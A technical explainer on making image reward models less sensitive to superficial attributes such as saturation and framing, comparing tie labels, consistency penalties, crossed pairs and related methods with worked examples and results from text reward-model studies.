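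Tie labels can't be better than the judgement behind them. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one commenter distinguishes items that look good at a glance from items that look good after careful inspection. The reply accepts that ties based on careful inspection can make a model rely less on first impressions, but can't make it better than the careful judgement itself. For pictures, this favours annotators who compare both versions at full size over those who glance at thumbnails.

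### How many ties to use, and which ones

A scorer that gives every picture the same score satisfies every tie perfectly, so human-rated pairs have to stay in the training set to rule this out. In the lake example, the average loss on human pairs is 0.69 with a constant score and 0.56 with the composition detector alone.

An early experiment on text supports mixing the two kinds of data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to revise documents just enough to change the correct label. Classifiers trained on both the originals and the revisions were less sensitive to irrelevant features, such as mentions of a film's genre, than classifiers trained on either alone. The experiment doesn't suggest a ratio for mixing, because the revisions changed what determined the label and left the rest alone,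 whereas a tied pair differs only in irrelevant features.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of the ratio. Let h be the share of human pairs in the training set. Let V be the average squared difference in the attribute within human pairs, and T the same quantity within ties. For a linear scorer with small score differences, and in the simplest case, the share of the shortcut's weight that survives is

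hV / (hV + (1 − h)T).

The lake pairs differ in saturation by 0.2, so V is 0.04. Ties between versions at 0.82 and 1.22 differ by 0.4, so T is 0.16. If 30 per cent of the training pairs are ties, about 37 per cent of the saturation weight remains. With versions at 0.67 and 1.5, only about 12 per cent remains. The lake example's score differences are too large for these figures to be exact, but stronger edits do remove more of the weight with the same number of ties, although no finite number of ties removes all of it.

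Stronger edits are also more likely to change what people think of the picture, so two images labelled as a tie may differ in real quality. In the simplest case, the same formula gives the resulting loss of weight on real quality, with differences in real quality in place of differences in the attribute. If half the training pairs are ties and their squared quality differences average a tenth of those in human pairs, 91 per cent of the weight remains. If the quality differences in the ties are as large as those in the human pairs, only half remains. Moderate saturation edits should keep the figure near 91 per cent, but careless crops could bring it much closer to half.

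Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested ties on a language model using invented hotels whose quality depended on details such as price, distance and rating. Irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size, correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary training reached 92 per cent accuracy on pairs like those in the training data, but only 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed so that the irrelevant details favoured the worse hotel. When ties made up 70 per cent of the training pairs, accuracy was still 92 per cent on the first kind of pair and rose to 87 per cent on the second. In a separate test on a small neural network, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25 to 70 per cent.

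A tie's slope depends on d, so a pair that the scorer already rates equally does not change it during training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on preferences alone, ranked 2,000 candidate ties by the size of the score difference, and kept those with the largest differences. They then trained a new model on 5,000 preference pairs and the selected ties. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 per cent accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 ties chosen at random.

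They also tried a task in which safe answers usually contained more copies of an emoji than unsafe ones, and the gain was smaller (68.4 against 59.3 per cent). Their ties were equal by construction, but among edited pictures an unusually large score difference may mean that the edit removed an object or ruined a face. Selecting the pairs with the largest differences would then concentrate the false accepts in the training set, so people should inspect the selected pairs again.

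Neither paper gives a rule for the best ratio, and the effect of ties on accuracy varies. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on pairs like the training data stayed at about 98 per cent for hotels but fell from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent for emojis. Some fall is natural when a model stops relying on a shortcut. A developer has to try several ratios and compare the remaining sensitivity with the loss of accuracy on pairs where the attribute doesn't help.

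### The consistency penalty

A consistency penalty adds λd² to the loss on the human pairs, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In a version for text, *reWordBench* (2025) paraphrases each answer, then trains a reward model to predict the original's rating while keeping its scores for the original and the paraphrase close. Robustness improved as the penalty grew stronger.

For small score differences, a tie label is equivalent to a consistency penalty with λ = 1/8, apart from the constant log 2. The two differ for large ones because the penalty's slope, 2λd, has no upper limit. If a crop accidentally removes a person and the score changes by 6 points, the tie label's slope is just under 0.5, while the penalty's is 1.5 even at λ = 1/8. A few false accepts can therefore dominate training with a consistency penalty, so tie labels are safer when the pairs are imperfect.

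With λ = 0.25, the running example has a penalty of 0.36 and a slope of 0.6. One step halves the saturation weight from 1.2 to 0.6 and again leaves the composition weight unchanged.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. HPSv2.1's scores vary so little between pictures that two versions of the same picture might differ by only 0.02. A penalty with λ = 0.25 would then come to 0.0001 and have almost no effect. Developers should apply the penalty on the scale that the Bradley–Terry loss uses.

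Too large a λ erases real preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of people genuinely prefer the vivid version of a market scene, and the training data include their choices as well as the penalty. The best score difference solves

σ(d) − 0.8 + 2λd = 0.

Without a penalty, d is 1.39, which matches the 80 per cent. At λ = 0.1, d falls to 0.68, which implies that 66 per cent prefer the vivid version. At λ = 1, it falls to 0.13, which implies 53 per cent, so the scorer barely reflects a preference that most people share.

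A tolerance band softens the penalty by ignoring small differences:

λ × max(0, |d| − ε)².

The penalty is zero while the difference stays within ε and grows beyond that. With ε = 0.3, the running example has a penalty of 0.20 and a slope of 0.45, and one step lowers the saturation weight to 0.75. Further steps lower it to 0.3 instead of 0. Human ratings can be used to set ε. If 55 per cent of people choose one version, a difference of 0.2 is accurate and should not be forced to zero.

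The band still allows small score differences that an optimiser can exploit, and these can add up. The five saturation factors from 0.67 to 1.5 have four steps between neighbours. If the developer trains only on neighbouring versions with ε = 0.3, the most vivid version can still score 1.2 points more than the most muted. Training on all ten pairs limits that difference to 0.3.

### Crossed pairs

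To make a crossed pair, the developer takes two images that a person has already chosen between, adds the attractive attribute to the rejected one and keeps the label. In the example, the muted version of the well-composed photograph should score higher than the vivid version of the badly composed one, but it scores 1.0 and the vivid one scores 1.6. The gap is −0.6, so the Bradley–Terry loss is 1.04.

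The slope has a size of 0.65 and changes both weights, because the pictures differ in both composition and colour. With a step size of 1, one step raises the composition weight from 0.6 to 1.25 and lowers the saturation weight from 1.2 to 0.55. The table compares this with the earlier methods at the same step size.

| Method | Starting loss | Composition weight after one step | Saturation weight after one step |
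|---|---|---|---|
| Tie label | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Consistency penalty, λ = 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same with a tolerance of 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Crossed pair | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.55 |

A developer can change the weight of any term, so the sizes of the steps aren't a ranking. A crossed pair has the advantage of also teaching the scorer to rely more on composition. Because the pair has a winner, the scorer can't satisfy it by giving every image the same score.

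But crossed pairs can push the saturation weight below zero, because if the rejected picture is always the more vivid one, the scorer can keep lowering its loss by marking down vivid colour. In the lake example, the winner is more saturated in 80 pairs and less saturated in 20. Adding 60 crossed pairs, each with the rejected picture 0.2 more saturated than the chosen one, brings the count to 80 each. The saturation weight becomes ln(80/80) = 0 and the composition weight stays at 1.10. With 100 crossed pairs, the count is 80 to 120 and the saturation weight falls to −0.41. A developer has to count how often the winner has more or less of the attribute across the human and crossed pairs, and stop adding crossed pairs when the two counts are equal.

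The kept label can also become wrong. Suppose 65 per cent of people prefer the well composed photograph when both are equally colourful, which corresponds to a gap of 0.6. If the step from 0.82 to 1.22 raises the other photograph's appeal by only 0.1, the gap is still 0.5 and 62 per cent prefer the well composed one. A larger step, from 0.67 to 1.5, might raise the other photograph's appeal by 0.8. The gap is then −0.2, and the original label is wrong because only 45 per cent prefer the well composed photograph.

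The label generally stays correct as long as the real improvement from the edit is smaller than the original gap in quality. Pairs on which nearly all raters agreed can therefore take a stronger edit than pairs decided by a narrow majority. Extreme saturation may make the label correct again because the picture looks garish, but training on that pair then teaches the model a justified dislike of garish colour and little about moderate saturation.

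Changing the framing is riskier. If a photograph lost because its subject stood awkwardly at the edge, centring the subject fixes the fault people objected to. A crossed pair for centring should therefore start from a picture that lost for an unrelated reason, such as a distorted hand.

### Random jitter with the label kept

Jitter augments human-rated pairs by randomly changing the saturation or sharpness of both images. A form of it was used to train the reward model based on Arena votes. Jitter needs no separate set of pairs, but it gives the model less information about the attribute than a tie does.

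Suppose each photograph in the example is equally likely to appear in its muted or vivid version. Half the time, both are muted or both are vivid, so the pair doesn't push the saturation weight either way. A quarter of the time, only the preferred photograph is vivid, which pushes the weight up with a force of 0.14. In the remaining quarter, only the rejected photograph is vivid, and this crossed pair pushes the weight down with a force of 0.65. The average is a downward push of 0.13, about half the tie label's 0.27.

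The gap widens for easy choices. If composition separated the photographs by 4 points instead of 0.6, the scorer would rank the pair correctly whatever the colours, and the average push would fall to 0.01. The tie's push would still be 0.27, because composition cancels out. With jitter, the scorer therefore learns least about saturation from clear human choices, which have the most reliable labels.

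Using the same random factor for both images is even worse. In a linear scorer, adding the same amount of saturation to both leaves the difference between their scores unchanged, so the jitter has no effect on the saturation weight. Each image needs an independent factor, but a strong factor can make the label wrong, as a crossed pair can.

### Giving suspect human pairs less weight

Edited pictures can also serve as probes that never enter the training set with a label of their own. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use them to find human choices that a text reward model gets right for superficial reasons. For each pair, they edit the preferred answer by removing formatting, repetition or polished phrases, and leave the rejected answer alone. The sensitivity of a pair is

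s = average change in the score gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference,

where μ sets the extra penalty for reversals. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair keeps its full weight if the edits leave its score gap unchanged, and drops to a tenth of that weight if the gap moves by 0.9 points or more. The first 5 per cent of training uses the plain loss. After that, the weights change as the model changes.

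Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, and tested them on RM-Bench. In the hard pairs of this benchmark, surface style is a poor guide to the better answer. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Model | Training | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
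| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

The gains are mostly on the hard pairs, as expected if the method reduces shortcuts. But the smaller model only improved from worse than chance to chance, which is 50 per cent with two possible answers. On two other benchmarks, the overall gains were about 2 to 3 points for the smaller model and less than 1 for the larger. The extra scoring increased the computation needed by 12 to 13 per cent.

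Accuracy depends on when the weights are calculated. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4 per cent, below the 69.0 per cent of plain training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so weights calculated at that stage penalise the wrong pairs.

They also tried training on the edited answers while keeping the original labels. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4 with a small weight on these pairs and to 73.8 with a larger one. Since removing a flattering feature from the winner resembles adding it to the loser, this is some evidence against crossed pairs. But the edits were rough. For ordinary answers, the automatic check required only 55 per cent overlap in wording, so some edited answers may have lost useful content and no longer deserved to be labelled the better answer.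 A moderate saturation edit is much less likely to remove useful content.

Down-weighting has a built-in limit, which the lake example can show. Suppose the developer probes only the 80 pairs in which the winner is more saturated, by reducing its saturation to the loser's level. The gap changes by the saturation weight, at first 1.39, so these pairs drop to a tenth of their influence. As the scorer becomes less sensitive, they regain influence and teach the shortcut again. Ignoring the extra penalty for reversals, the process settles where

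s = ln(80(1 − s)/20),

which gives a saturation weight of 0.56. That is well below 1.39, and also below the composition weight of 1.10, so composition now decides when the two disagree. But the shortcut survives, and an optimiser could still use it.

Probing all 100 pairs would be a mistake because the formula uses the absolute change in the gap, so the 20 pairs that contradict the shortcut would lose as much weight as the 80 that support it. Liu, Miao and colleagues partly avoid this for length by shortening a preferred answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. An image version needs the same restriction for every attribute.

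### Penalising dependence on measured attributes

PRISM doesn't need edited pairs at all. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure possible shortcuts in each text and penalise the reward model when its scores follow them. If m is the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K is near 1 when the two answers have similar measured attributes and near 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it gives well-matched pairs slightly more influence, which makes sense because a shortcut can't explain a choice between them. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each attribute across a training batch. Code measures length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. Both λ values rise from 0.01 to 0.1 in the first half of training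 and then fall to 0.06.

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, PRISM averaged 87.8 per cent, against 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 87.0 for the best competing method. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0, slightly above the next-best model's 70.1, but it scored 46.9 on the hard pairs, where one competitor scored 53.0. The RM-Bench models were trained on different data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

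The more direct evidence is that PRISM's scores had near-zero correlations with the shortcuts themselves, while the Bradley–Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and flattery. Ye and colleagues also used PRISM's scores to choose among eight answers and to train a language model with DPO. In both cases, PRISM gave higher win rates than the competing reward models, and the answers were of moderate length.

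The main results don't separate the two terms, but K probably contributes little. With λ₁ at its maximum of 0.1, K raises the influence of a perfectly matched pair by only about 5 per cent when the score gap is zero.

An image version could replace length with colourfulness, edge strength and distance from the middle. It would avoid editing artefacts and could use every picture in the training set. However, a correlation compares pictures with different content. In the lake example, good composition and rich colour tend to occur together, so a scorer that judged composition perfectly and ignored colour would still correlate with saturation. Forcing the correlation to zero across the lake pairs, with the composition weight held at 1.10, would require a saturation weight of about −0.33. The scorer would then mark down every vivid copy, even though this measure would show no bias.

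A correlation can also miss a strong response. If a score peaks at moderate saturation and falls off evenly on both sides, the correlation is zero. This is partly welcome for saturation, since people dislike both extremes, but a zero correlation doesn't show that the model is insensitive. Developers therefore still need counterfactual pairs for testing, even if they train without them.

### Which layers to train, and from what starting point

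Training only the last layer may not be enough, though it is a natural choice because the LAION predictor is already a small network on top of CLIP's fixed embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the score is their weighted sum. If extra saturation raises the first number in landscapes and the second in portraits, tied pairs from both kinds of scene can reach d = 0 only if both weights are zero, and the scorer then ignores everything. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to ignore saturation without ignoring quality, but the conflict remains wherever an attribute and real quality change the embedding in the same directions.

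Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023, cited by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues) argue that retraining the last layer is enough to make supervised models robust to spurious correlations. That could work for saturation if CLIP represents it separately from content. It is less likely to work for centring, because CLIP's pooling step loses information about objects near the edge, and no later layer can recover it. The last layer can give less weight to features that are easier to detect when the subject is centred, but those may include features of the subject itself. Training the earlier layers as well could let the scorer represent the subject equally well whether it is centred or near the edge.

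The model's starting point also matters. Moya, Matlia and colleagues compared training a model from scratch on preferences and ties with further training a model that had already learned the shortcut. They measured the average squared score difference in new ties, and accuracy when the irrelevant details carried no information.

| Task | Training | Accuracy without the shortcut | Squared difference in ties |
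|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | preferences only | 73.4% | 27.4 |
| Hotels | continued, with 2,000 ties | 86.9% | 32.8 |
| Hotels | fresh, with 2,000 ties | 95.8% | 0.5 |
| Emojis | preferences only | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| Emojis | continued, with 2,000 ties | 81.7% | 24.7 |
| Emojis | fresh, with 2,000 ties | 84.0% | 0.7 |

Continued training improved accuracy but also widened the score differences between tied images. Longer training may have spread all the scores further apart, increasing the effect of real quality relative to the shortcut without reducing the shortcut's own effect. Anyone who adds ties to a finished scorer such as PickScore should therefore compare the result with a run that starts from the original CLIP model. The improved accuracy may be enough for a best-of-n selector, but for a generator that can raise saturation without limit, the remaining sensitivity matters more than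 accuracy.

### Measurements that reveal each failure

The basic measurement is the score difference in new counterfactual pairs, but it shrinks whenever all scores shrink. Dividing it by the typical score gap in human preference pairs corrects for this. The developer should also keep the sign, because squaring the difference hides whether the model scores vivid or muted pictures higher.

| Failure | What to measure on new pictures | Warning sign |
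|---|---|---|
| The shortcut remains | score difference in ties, relative to the gap in human pairs | clearly above zero |
| The shortcut has reversed | the same difference with its sign, more of the attribute minus less | clearly below zero |
| The scores are nearly constant | accuracy on unedited human pairs, and the spread of the scores | both fall |
| The loss has erased real preferences | accuracy on pairs in which people clearly preferred one dose | close to 50 per cent |
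| Crossed pairs have false labels | new human ratings of a sample | people prefer the edited picture |
| The last layer can't separate attribute and content | score differences for each kind of scene, and human-pair accuracy | some scenes stay sensitive, or accuracy falls as they improve |

Developers can also check a scorer's accuracy on edited versions of human-labelled pairs. They make three versions of each pair, in which the preferred picture is more saturated than the other, equally saturated, or less saturated. The edits must be mild enough that the human label still holds. A scorer that ignores saturation is equally accurate on all three versions. One that still rewards saturation is most accurate on the first, and an over-corrected one is most accurate on the last. Moya, Matlia and colleagues warn that testing only the last version would make over-correction look like success.

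Their emoji results show why a developer needs both kinds of measurement. After fresh training with all the ties, the score difference within ties had almost vanished, yet accuracy was 92.6 per cent when emojis favoured the right answer, 84.0 when they were uninformative and 75.5 when they favoured the wrong one. The ties used in training and testing came only from the safe answers that raters should prefer, so the model may have stayed sensitive to emojis in unsafe answers. Developers working with images can avoid this gap by making ties from rejected pictures as well as preferred ones.

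## What training on controlled pairs has achieved

Searches found no study that trains an image reward model on pairs differing only in saturation, sharpness, cropping or centring and compares it with one not trained on such pairs. None of the searches named centring, so they are most likely to have missed a study of that attribute. The nearest evidence comes from image scorers trained on pairs that differ in one other respect, and from text reward models trained to ignore properties such as length.

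Image researchers already make pictures suitable for counterfactual pairs but use them differently. *PhotoFramer* (2025) uses human-annotated cropping datasets to build image pairs with shifted or tighter framing, and labels one version good and the other poor. The Arena reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* was trained on pictures with random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, but none of its training pairs contained two versions of the same picture.

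### Edited pictures ranked by quality

*Beyond Absolute Scores* trains an aesthetic predictor on edited pictures, labelled with how much better or worse each edit made them. One experiment isolates the benefit of comparing pictures with the same content. In the last stage of training, the predictor scored an original and up to seven edited copies, and was rewarded for ranking them correctly. A second version trained on shuffled groups, so it compared unrelated scenes.

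Training on matched groups gave an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.676, compared with 0.653 for shuffled groups, and did better on all three test collections. According to the paper, a model that compares unrelated scenes learns which subjects tend to score well, whereas when it compares versions of one scene, only the edit can explain the difference. This stage used only 1,000 original pictures. AI models supplied the labels, but on a sample of 500 pairs their estimates of the differences had a rank correlation of 0.74 with people's.

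The finished predictor seems better at recognising excessive colour. People gave one damaged picture, with garish saturation and muddled texture, a score of 2.17. GPT-5 gave it 8.75, an earlier aesthetic model gave it 8.05, and the new predictor gave it 3.17. This example is hand-picked, but it fits the training's aim of making the model respond correctly to edits. The experiment supports the idea that same-content pairs give an image scorer a clearer signal than ordinary pairs do, but it can't show whether tie labels on such pairs would make the scorer less sensitive.

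### One picture with two captions

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, worked on a different shortcut, in which a reward model predicts the winner from style without checking whether the picture matches the prompt. This often works because the two pictures in an ordinary preference pair, made from one prompt, differ in style, artefacts and accuracy all at once. For example, training a general model on human preferences to produce HPSv3 raised its agreement with human choices in ImageReward's test set from 56.6 to 66.8 per cent, but lowered its average accuracy on eight tests of composition, position and counting from 89.4 to 76.5 per cent.

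Their remedy, CrossPairs, keeps the picture fixed and changes the caption. For example, a picture of a black mug holding red liquid comes with one caption that describes it correctly and another that swaps the colours. The model learns to score the picture higher with the correct caption. The picture's style can't explain which caption is labelled correct, because both captions come with the same picture.

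The same feature stops CrossPairs from removing a preference for saturation. Su and colleagues split the score into two parts,

r(x, p) = a(x) + m(x, p),

where a(x) is the picture's average score over all prompts and m(x, p) is the part that depends on the match with prompt p. When the model compares two captions for one picture, a(x) appears on both sides and cancels. Suppose a vivid picture gets a bonus of 1.2 points for its colour, plus 0.5 for the right caption or 0.1 for the wrong one. The totals are 1.7 and 1.3, and the gap is 0.4 whether the colour bonus is 1.2, 0 or 10. CrossPairs therefore give the model no direct reason to change the bonus, while the human pairs in the same training set can still reinforce it.

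Su and colleagues trained a reward model on 37,444 CrossPairs, about 24 per cent of the total, and 119,765 human comparisons from ImageReward's data. They made the CrossPairs from existing datasets on counting, position and colour, so they needed no new pictures or human ratings. They mainly compared this model with an otherwise identical one trained only on the human comparisons. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

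| Test | Human pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, ImageReward's test set | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Human preferences, Pick-a-Pic | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| Eight visual tests, average | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Which generated picture fits the prompt better (MJ-Bench) | 62.4 | 68.0 |

Before any preference training, the underlying model scored 85.4 per cent on the visual tests, so CrossPairs restored nearly all of the lost ability on average. Accuracy improved on seven of the eight tests but fell from 78.9 to 74.5 per cent on the eighth, which concerns spatial relations. With a second underlying model, the visual average also rose, from 69.4 to 73.6 per cent, and agreement with human preferences hardly changed.

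The pairing itself seems to matter as well as the extra data. Su and colleagues trained another version on the same visual datasets, formatted as ordinary questions and answers. It scored 82.2 per cent on the visual tests and 65.2 per cent on ImageReward's test set, slightly below the CrossPairs version on both.

The two reward models differed much more when used to train a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator was tested on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. With the reward model trained only on human pairs, accuracy fell from about 46 per cent at iteration 10 to about 39 per cent at iteration 50. With the CrossPairs reward model, it reached 61.5 per cent. In best-of-n selection, which only chooses among finished pictures, the two reward models differed only slightly, and the CrossPairs model did not always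 do better. Such a test can therefore miss a fault that matters in training.

Su and colleagues checked whether the generators still made attractive pictures by scoring their outputs for 512 prompts with the LAION aesthetic predictor. Stable Diffusion averaged 6.42 with or without CrossPairs. SANA, a second generator, averaged 6.41 with CrossPairs and 6.50 without. These scores and the unchanged agreement with human preferences are reasonable evidence that the extra pairs did little harm to general appeal.

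The aesthetic predictor would be a poor check for a desensitised scorer, though, because it may mark a generator's pictures down when the generator stops exaggerating colour. Hong and colleagues believed this had happened when they added their artefact reward. There is also no sign that CrossPairs weakened the preference for crisp pictures. Su and colleagues describe the pictures made with their reward model as crisp and those made with ImageReward as less sharp.

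Including a substantial share of controlled pairs from CrossPairs in the training data did not reduce the scorer's agreement with human choices. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to desensitising, which has to weaken the scorer's response to style, because these pairs strengthened its response to the prompt.

### Five superficial features of text

Experiments on text reward models do try to make the models less sensitive to particular attributes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five attributes of chatbot answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it, as in *RATE*. Three people judged each pair.

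Reward models and AI judges preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60 per cent of cases, and disagreed with the human majority in about 40 per cent. The training data of the four reward models in the study partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had chosen the answer formatted as a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other answer was not. As in the lake example, a model could learn to favour a feature because it often accompanied the winner.

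Bharadwaj and colleagues made a text version of the crossed pair. They took human-rated pairs in which neither answer showed the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each attribute, compared with roughly 80,000 pairs in the reward models' original training set. For structure and jargon they also added 250 ordinary examples. They trained the existing reward models further on this data and compared them with the original versions. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

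| Attribute | Preference for the exaggerated answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. Both columns are needed because, for length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often but agreed with people only slightly more. They may also have stopped choosing some long answers that were better.

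Structure is the closest parallel to colour, because people like it too. Before training on the crossed pairs, the reward models preferred the structured answer about as often as people did, so there was no average excess to remove. The training reduced the preference anyway, and disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent. That rise could be chance, but one would expect it after training a model to reject something people often want. A developer who made crossed pairs for saturation without first measuring how much people like saturation could make the same mistake.

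GPT-4o had edited only the rejected answer in each training pair, so the reward model could have learned to penalise rewriting in general. But both answers in the test pairs were rewrites, so such a penalty would largely have cancelled out. The large falls for vagueness and jargon are therefore probably real reductions in sensitivity to those attributes.

Treatment for a single attribute left the reward models' average scores on RewardBench essentially unchanged. When Bharadwaj and colleagues treated length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 crossed pairs for each, the average score fell by only about 0.9 per cent. The models then preferred the jargon-filled answer in just over 23 per cent of cases, down from 47.5 and close to people's 20.9. For length, the figure fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, still well above people's 33.7. The same number of pairs thus removed nearly all of the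 excess preference for jargon but only a little over half of the excess for length.

### Varying length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used far more data on a single attribute, length. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. They then had GPT-4o-mini write some variants that kept an answer's meaning but changed its length, and others that kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong information.

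Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues shorten A to B's length without changing its meaning. If the model then prefers B to the shortened A, they conclude that it had chosen A for its length. To discourage the model from using length, they add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. Another pair teaches it to judge by content, by preferring A to a version of the same length with worse content. About 47 per cent of the original pairs met their test for length bias, and these produced 412,286 training pairs.

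They trained an existing reward model further on this set, once by updating all its weights and once by training only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Its first row covers pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, in which the preferred answer was much shorter. The other rows are parts of RewardBench.

| Test | Untreated | Whole model trained | LoRA only |
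|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer is better | 24.9 | 49.3 | 24.8 |
| Chat | 71.8 | 49.1 | 73.2 |
| Harder chat | 48.5 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 33.4 | 52.9 | 33.2 |
| Reasoning | 42.0 | 49.5 | 42.7 |

Kim and colleagues interpret these results as showing less length bias with no loss of general performance, since the RewardBench average rose slightly, from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent. But every figure for the fully trained model is within three points of 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The rise in the first row could mean that the model now ignores length and judges content well, or that it no longer distinguishes between answers. The fall of nearly 23 points on ordinary chat is a serious loss if the untreated model's success there reflected quality, but a smaller one if it mostly reflected length. A matching test on pairs in which the longer answer is better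 would help to separate these explanations.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that the treated reward model had lost all useful information about quality. Kim and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model, and had an AI judge compare its answers with those of Llama 2, an older chatbot. The language model won 25.7 per cent of comparisons before this training, 28.5 per cent after training with the untreated reward model, and 32.6 per cent after training with the treated one, although its answers were then only about half as long. Adjusted for length, the last two figures were 19.0 and 37.2 per cent.

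LoRA had no effect on length bias here, even with more than 400,000 pairs, but Bharadwaj and colleagues used it with some success. A developer who trains only a few added weights in an image scorer should therefore check that the sensitivity has fallen, not just that accuracy has not dropped.

### The effect of extra training data

Neither of these studies compares the treated reward model with one given the same amount of ordinary preference data. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that comparison in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to describe which features a reward model responds to, then checked the descriptions by adding or removing each feature and rescoring the answers. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

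GPT-4o then added these features to rejected answers, again producing crossed pairs. A filter removed pairs in which the chosen answer was no longer better, and He and colleagues trained three reward models on the rest. In the table, "general data" means an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

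| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | general data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | crossed pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | general data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | crossed pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
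| Skywork | general data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork | crossed pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The crossed pairs gave the best result on both bias tests for all three models and lowered JudgeBench scores by no more than 1.3 points. But general data alone produced between 60 and 71 per cent of the improvement on RewardHackBench. Comparing the treated model only with the untreated one would have made all of that improvement appear to come from the crossed pairs. On JudgeBiasBench, the crossed pairs did account for most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, barely improved on either test.

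RewardHackBench also reports results by category, of which style is the closest to the problem in images. In that category, crossed pairs did slightly worse than general data for FsfairX and RM-Mistral and equally well for Skywork. Crossed pairs helped more with other faults, such as flattery and broken reasoning.

### Why images may behave differently

In text, people can often judge an edit neutral or harmful because the quality of an answer is partly separate from its wording. If an answer gives the right boiling point of water, repeating it in another sentence makes the answer longer but no more correct. The human judgements in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues reflect this, since people preferred the longer answer in only a third of cases and the jargon-filled one in only a fifth. Training against these attributes therefore moved the reward models in the right direction. DynaCF and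 PRISM, the text methods described earlier, also benefit from this partial separation of quality and wording.

Colour and framing are part of what people judge when they rate a picture, as the scenery ratings from Parraga and colleagues and the example of the lone figure by the sea illustrated. For such attributes, a reward model should be trained to prefer one version of an image over the other as often as people do, which may be well above or below 50 per cent of the time. The result for structure suggests what can happen when training goes past that rate.

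True ties are also easier to find in text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie because, however well formatted they are, neither answers the question. Two pictures of a lake would likewise tie as responses to a request for a violin. Such pairs could teach a scorer not to reward colour in a picture that ignores its prompt, but they would not teach it how much colour should count in a picture that fits the prompt.

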